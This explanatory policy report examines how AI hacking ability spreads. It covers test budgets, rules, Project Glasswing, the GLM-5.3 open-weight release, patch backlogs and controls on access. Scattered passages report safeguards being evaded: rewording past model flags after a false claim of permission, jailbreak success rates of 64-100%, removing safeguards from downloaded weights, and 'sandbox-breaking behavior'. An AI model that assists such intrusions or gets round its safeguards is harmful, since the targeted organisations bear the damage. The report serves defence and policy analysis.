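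METR's expenditure horizon instead compares the model with people. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve equal improvement, and above which the person is better value. METR estimated it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

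These figures are sensitive to the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% speedup took $1,000 of human work, the horizons would shrink to $120 and $160, and at $10,000 they would grow to $14,400 and $9,400. The figures include the cost of computing for experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the spending. METR also had to rerun the agents' solutions many times, because some apparent speedups were only random variation.

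### What the rules require

Legal rules on testing are mostly based on the computing power used in training. Ord notes that the EU's AI Act applies its stricter duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and that California's AI safety law uses training compute and company revenue to decide which developers it covers. But Ord also cites an estimate that 10 times more inference can improve results as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute. On that basis, a model trained with half the EU's threshold could, with 10 times more inference, perform like one trained with 1.5 to 5 times the threshold.

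Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The July 2025 text asks signatories to avoid underestimating their models' abilities, including by adjusting the computing power allowed at test time. It also asks them to give testers enough computing power for long runs and repeats, but sets no minimum. Signatories must update their risk report when a model's abilities change materially, for example because it gets more inference compute, but the code does not list a fall in price as a reason.

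California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to review it at least once a year, but lets them choose the tests and budgets.

Company policies have tended to describe the attacker a test should represent, but not how much to spend on the test. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests with enough resources to represent a realistic attacker. It required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months' worth of later improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework aimed to measure the most capability an expected attacker could get from a model. Neither policy listed a fall in the cost of an ability as a reason to retest.

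In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown proposed updating such frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. A rule about falling costs could use the lag formula. If a test finds a dangerous ability that costs $20,000 per success, and the developer thinks attackers would pay $1,000, a 13-fold yearly fall in costs would close the gap in about 14 months. Because costs can fall much faster than average, the developer would need to check again well before then.

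## How much time does restricting release buy?

A test that reveals a dangerous ability early helps only if people act on the result before the ability spreads. A developer can try to delay the spread by restricting who may use a model, as Anthropic did in 2026 with a model that was unusually good at hacking.

### The adaptation buffer

According to Pilz and colleagues, the best-funded developers usually reach new abilities first, so they are likely to be the first to encounter a dangerous one, such as skill at hacking or weapon design. These developers can test for it and warn governments while smaller developers are still catching up. Pilz and colleagues call this interval a "critical period".

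Governments could use that time to control other things an attacker needs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Large developers could use it to build defences. By the time a smaller developer catches up, the leaders will probably have a better model, and even if they don't, they can afford to run many more copies.

The plan works better in some fields than in others. A software company can fix a flaw once it knows about it, but even a very good model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. There may also be no warning, because developers can miss an ability in their own models and thieves can steal the weights. Some dangerous abilities may appear first in small specialised models, which can take far less computation to train than general ones. DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the training computation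 that GPT-3 used.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, named this time the "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. It runs from the first demonstration of an ability at the frontier until the ability is widely available. Toner thinks governments should use it to prepare, because permanently stopping the spread would require ever more intrusive controls as more people become able to afford the ability. Pilz and colleagues agree that society should prepare, but they think governments should also be ready to block the spread of abilities that nobody can defend against.

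A buffer helps only to the extent that defenders fix problems before it ends. If they have N problems and fix r a day, N − rB remain after a buffer of B days. Restricting release can increase B, but it does not increase r unless defenders get the model early.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it restricted access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

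On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai judged the model so capable at exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls. During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model.

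On 30 October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing each. Mozilla had released those versions between 17 September and 26 October.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Selected defenders get Mythos Preview | 0 |
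| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 143 |
| 30 October | Epoch AI reports the $1,000 attacks | 206 |

A downloadable model came just under five months after the first demonstration. Anthropic's restrictions account for at most the first 63 days of that time. The other 80 days depended on Fable 5's safeguards and on how long Z.ai needed to catch up.

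Five months was shorter than past experience suggested. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If the frontier as a whole had taken seven months to catch up, and open-weight models had followed their usual four months later, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview around March 2027. One did so about six months earlier. In July, UK AISI had estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but it could not say whether they would repeat Mythos Preview’s jump.

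Epoch AI's $1,000 is the price for GLM-5.3 only. There is no matching price for Mythos Preview in April, so these dates show how access spread, not how fast the cost fell. The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, or at least $16,700 per version. An attacker starting from nothing would pay between the two figures, and less for each later version.

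### Are the two abilities comparable?

The two models are close at building working attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Anthropic ran the same test on both, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts against 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference well within chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to call open-weight models dangerous. But it also has a reason to defend its own model's lead, and this result showed that most of that lead was gone.

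Axios also reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, which measures skill at finding known vulnerabilities, with a score of 84.5%. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking exercises, so the model may have caught up in hacking sooner than in other work.

The Firefox result is weaker evidence of a match. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on flaws that Mozilla's published fixes had already pointed to, whereas Mythos Preview became famous for finding flaws that nobody knew about. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after Epoch had spent about $100,000 on computing. Ho's review found that Mythos Preview made a real gain in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. So GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, where Mythos Preview had the clearer lead, but there is little evidence on whether it has matched it at finding them.

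### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, six weeks after Project Glasswing launched, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Progress in security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and Anthropic says it now depends on how fast they can verify, report and fix them.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and would report 827 more. Maintainers had fixed 75. Several of them, often short of time and staff, asked Anthropic to slow its reports so that they could design the fixes properly.

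These numbers can go into the buffer formula. Maintainers had 1,357 flaws to fix and had fixed 75 in about 45 days, or 1.7 a day. At that pace they would fix about 240 in the 143 days before GLM-5.3 became downloadable, leaving more than 1,100. Fixing them all in that time would have required working almost six times as fast. The estimate is rough and probably too pessimistic, since maintainers had only just received many of the reports in May.

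Large companies seem to have fixed flaws faster. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product when they have a fix ready, so most of these disclosures probably came with fixes.

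Not everyone trusts the totals. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic later published a ledger, and the security firm VulnCheck examined it. Claude had rated the severity of the flaws itself. In one batch of five findings, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

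That is a repair rate of about 4%. If many of the reports are false alarms, the real backlog is smaller than it looks, but maintainers still have to read every report to identify the false alarms.

A fix also has to reach users. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12, so attackers have enough time if a fix becomes public several days before users receive it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, in the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, point out that phone operating systems and router firmware have the same delay. Many routers get updates far less often than browsers, so the weekly schedule is close to the best case.

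### Have attacks increased?

*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Edelman) reports that Epoch AI and Ipsos polled American adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase in cyber incidents. Fable 5 came out in June, so the result is a fair test of Anthropic's decision to sell a model of that class with safeguards. It is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for only a few weeks by September. A poll of individuals can also miss attacks on companies, and it can detect only fairly large changes.

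*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks that involve AI, has 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The list counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from investigators paying more attention. The rise doesn't conflict with the poll, because about a hundred extra attacks, most of them on organisations, would not show up in a survey of the general population.

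Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month since its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. But attribution is hard when the attacker runs the model privately, because no provider has a record of the requests. The reports on 170 of the 289 attacks on the public list since 2023 name no model.

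### Thirty days of early access

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Thirty days is about half the head start that Glasswing's first partners had over the public, and about a fifth of the time before GLM-5.3 became downloadable. It is long enough to test a model well, since METR's most expensive runs took five days each, but too short to fix many flaws. At last spring's pace, open-source maintainers would fix about 50 in that time, and only if the government passed the findings on to them.

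The 30 days would add to the buffer because they come before the public demonstration, when everyone else begins catching up. But the framework does not bind Z.ai, which chose its own 14-day delay.

The US government has also used export controls, a blunter method. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. For those 19 days, customers who had been using the models to secure their software also lost access.

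### The dispute over open weights

Fasano and colleagues object mainly to how Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Epoch AI's team described its work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company that hosted the model.

Stronger safeguards would help only for a while, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. UK AISI stresses that a release is permanent because copies are by then on other people's machines. Pilz and colleagues also call publication irreversible and suggest giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers.

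Falling costs make the permanence of a release matter more, by an amount that depends on what gets cheaper. A downloaded model gets cheaper to run only as fast as chips and software improve. If only chips improved, at about 1.4-fold a year, the $1,000 attack would still cost about $510 after two years. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, which relies on new models, it would cost about $6. Stopping further open-weight releases would therefore slow the spread of an ability considerably, even though existing copies would stay in circulation. That would require agreement among developers in several countries, and they are still releasing weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about ten weeks after GLM-5.3, and Ament and colleagues had already judged from early benchmark results that it might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

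Tabarrok thinks the threat is smaller than it appears, because frontier models also get cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A company that defends itself with the latest closed model therefore gets a better tool than the attacker's, at a falling price. There is good evidence that prices are falling, but the cheapest model for a job is often an open one. UK AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later, on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Defenders can use the cheap open models too, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 helps defenders.

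The harder problem for Tabarrok's argument is that cheap tokens speed up finding flaws far more than repairing them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its owner fixes 95. If an attacker's weaker model has an independent 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one. With 99 fixed, that chance drops to 20%. Better and cheaper models help the owner get from 95 to 99 only if somebody has time to check and install the repairs. AI may take over more of that work, which would shift the balance towards defenders.

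Open weights also help defenders because, as UK AISI notes, a provider cannot change or discontinue a model that its users have downloaded. A hospital that scans its systems with a downloaded model would not have lost its scanner in the 12 June withdrawal.

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on hardening their systems. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, had just urged organisations to do the same. Uren is probably right about the long run, but a few months still matter to a maintainer with a list of known flaws to fix. CAISI (2026) estimated that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model of that moment, was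 about four months behind the frontier on hacking, and UK AISI estimated four to seven months, so restricting release could still give maintainers some time.

### Prices, identity checks and usage limits

A developer that sells access to a capability can raise the price, verify its customers or cap each customer's use. These controls apply only to the developer's own service, so how long they delay the capability's spread depends on when people can get it another way.

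A person can get an AI capability through a given route once that route is open and its price has fallen to what they will pay. The wait for that route is however long it takes to meet both conditions, and the person's actual wait is the shortest across all routes.

The table applies this to an attacker willing to pay $1,000, with costs falling 13-fold a year. It assumes that an open-weight model with the same ability costs what the closed one would have cost on that date without a surcharge.

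| Situation | Ability that first costs $1,000 | Ability that first costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | No wait | 14 months |
| Tenfold surcharge, no open-weight match | 11 months | 25 months |
| Tenfold surcharge, open-weight match after 5 months | 5 months | 14 months |
| Identity checks that stop every attacker, open-weight match after 5 months | 5 months | 14 months |

In this example, controls therefore delay the cheap ability by five months at most. They don't delay the expensive one, because nobody could afford it before an open-weight model matched it. Restricting a model delays access most when a dangerous ability is cheap from the first day. When an ability starts out expensive, its price already limits access, although a sudden price drop can shorten that delay. If the open-weight model were 45 times cheaper than the closed one, as DeepSeek's was on UK AISI's tasks, the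 $20,000 ability would cost about $450 after five months.

A surcharge also raises costs for defenders, who have to search all their software for vulnerabilities, while an attacker needs to find only one. A developer can charge security teams less, but it has to verify them first.

Safeguards alone can't tell whether a request to test a network for weaknesses comes from its owner or a thief, and identity checks can help with this. Uren describes a young hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 after claiming to have permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten requests as possible violations, and the hacker got past all ten flags by rewording. A developer that had checked the claim could have stopped the work. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic now require users to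 register for their most cyber-capable models. Such checks would also let a developer block fewer honest requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong.

Usage limits slow down expensive jobs. With a cap of $100 a day, a $1,000 attack on a browser would take ten days, and by then a weekly update would probably have closed the flaw it exploits. The cap fails if the attacker can open ten accounts, so it needs identity checks as well. The cap would also slow a defender who wants to scan a large program quickly, unless verified defenders get a higher limit.

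A closed developer's checks and limits don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded model, but few people own the hardware to do so. Even Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would fill the memory of five top gaming graphics cards. Many users will instead rent access from a hosting company, which could apply the same checks and limits. That would delay amateurs more than criminal groups or governments, who can buy or rent their own machines.
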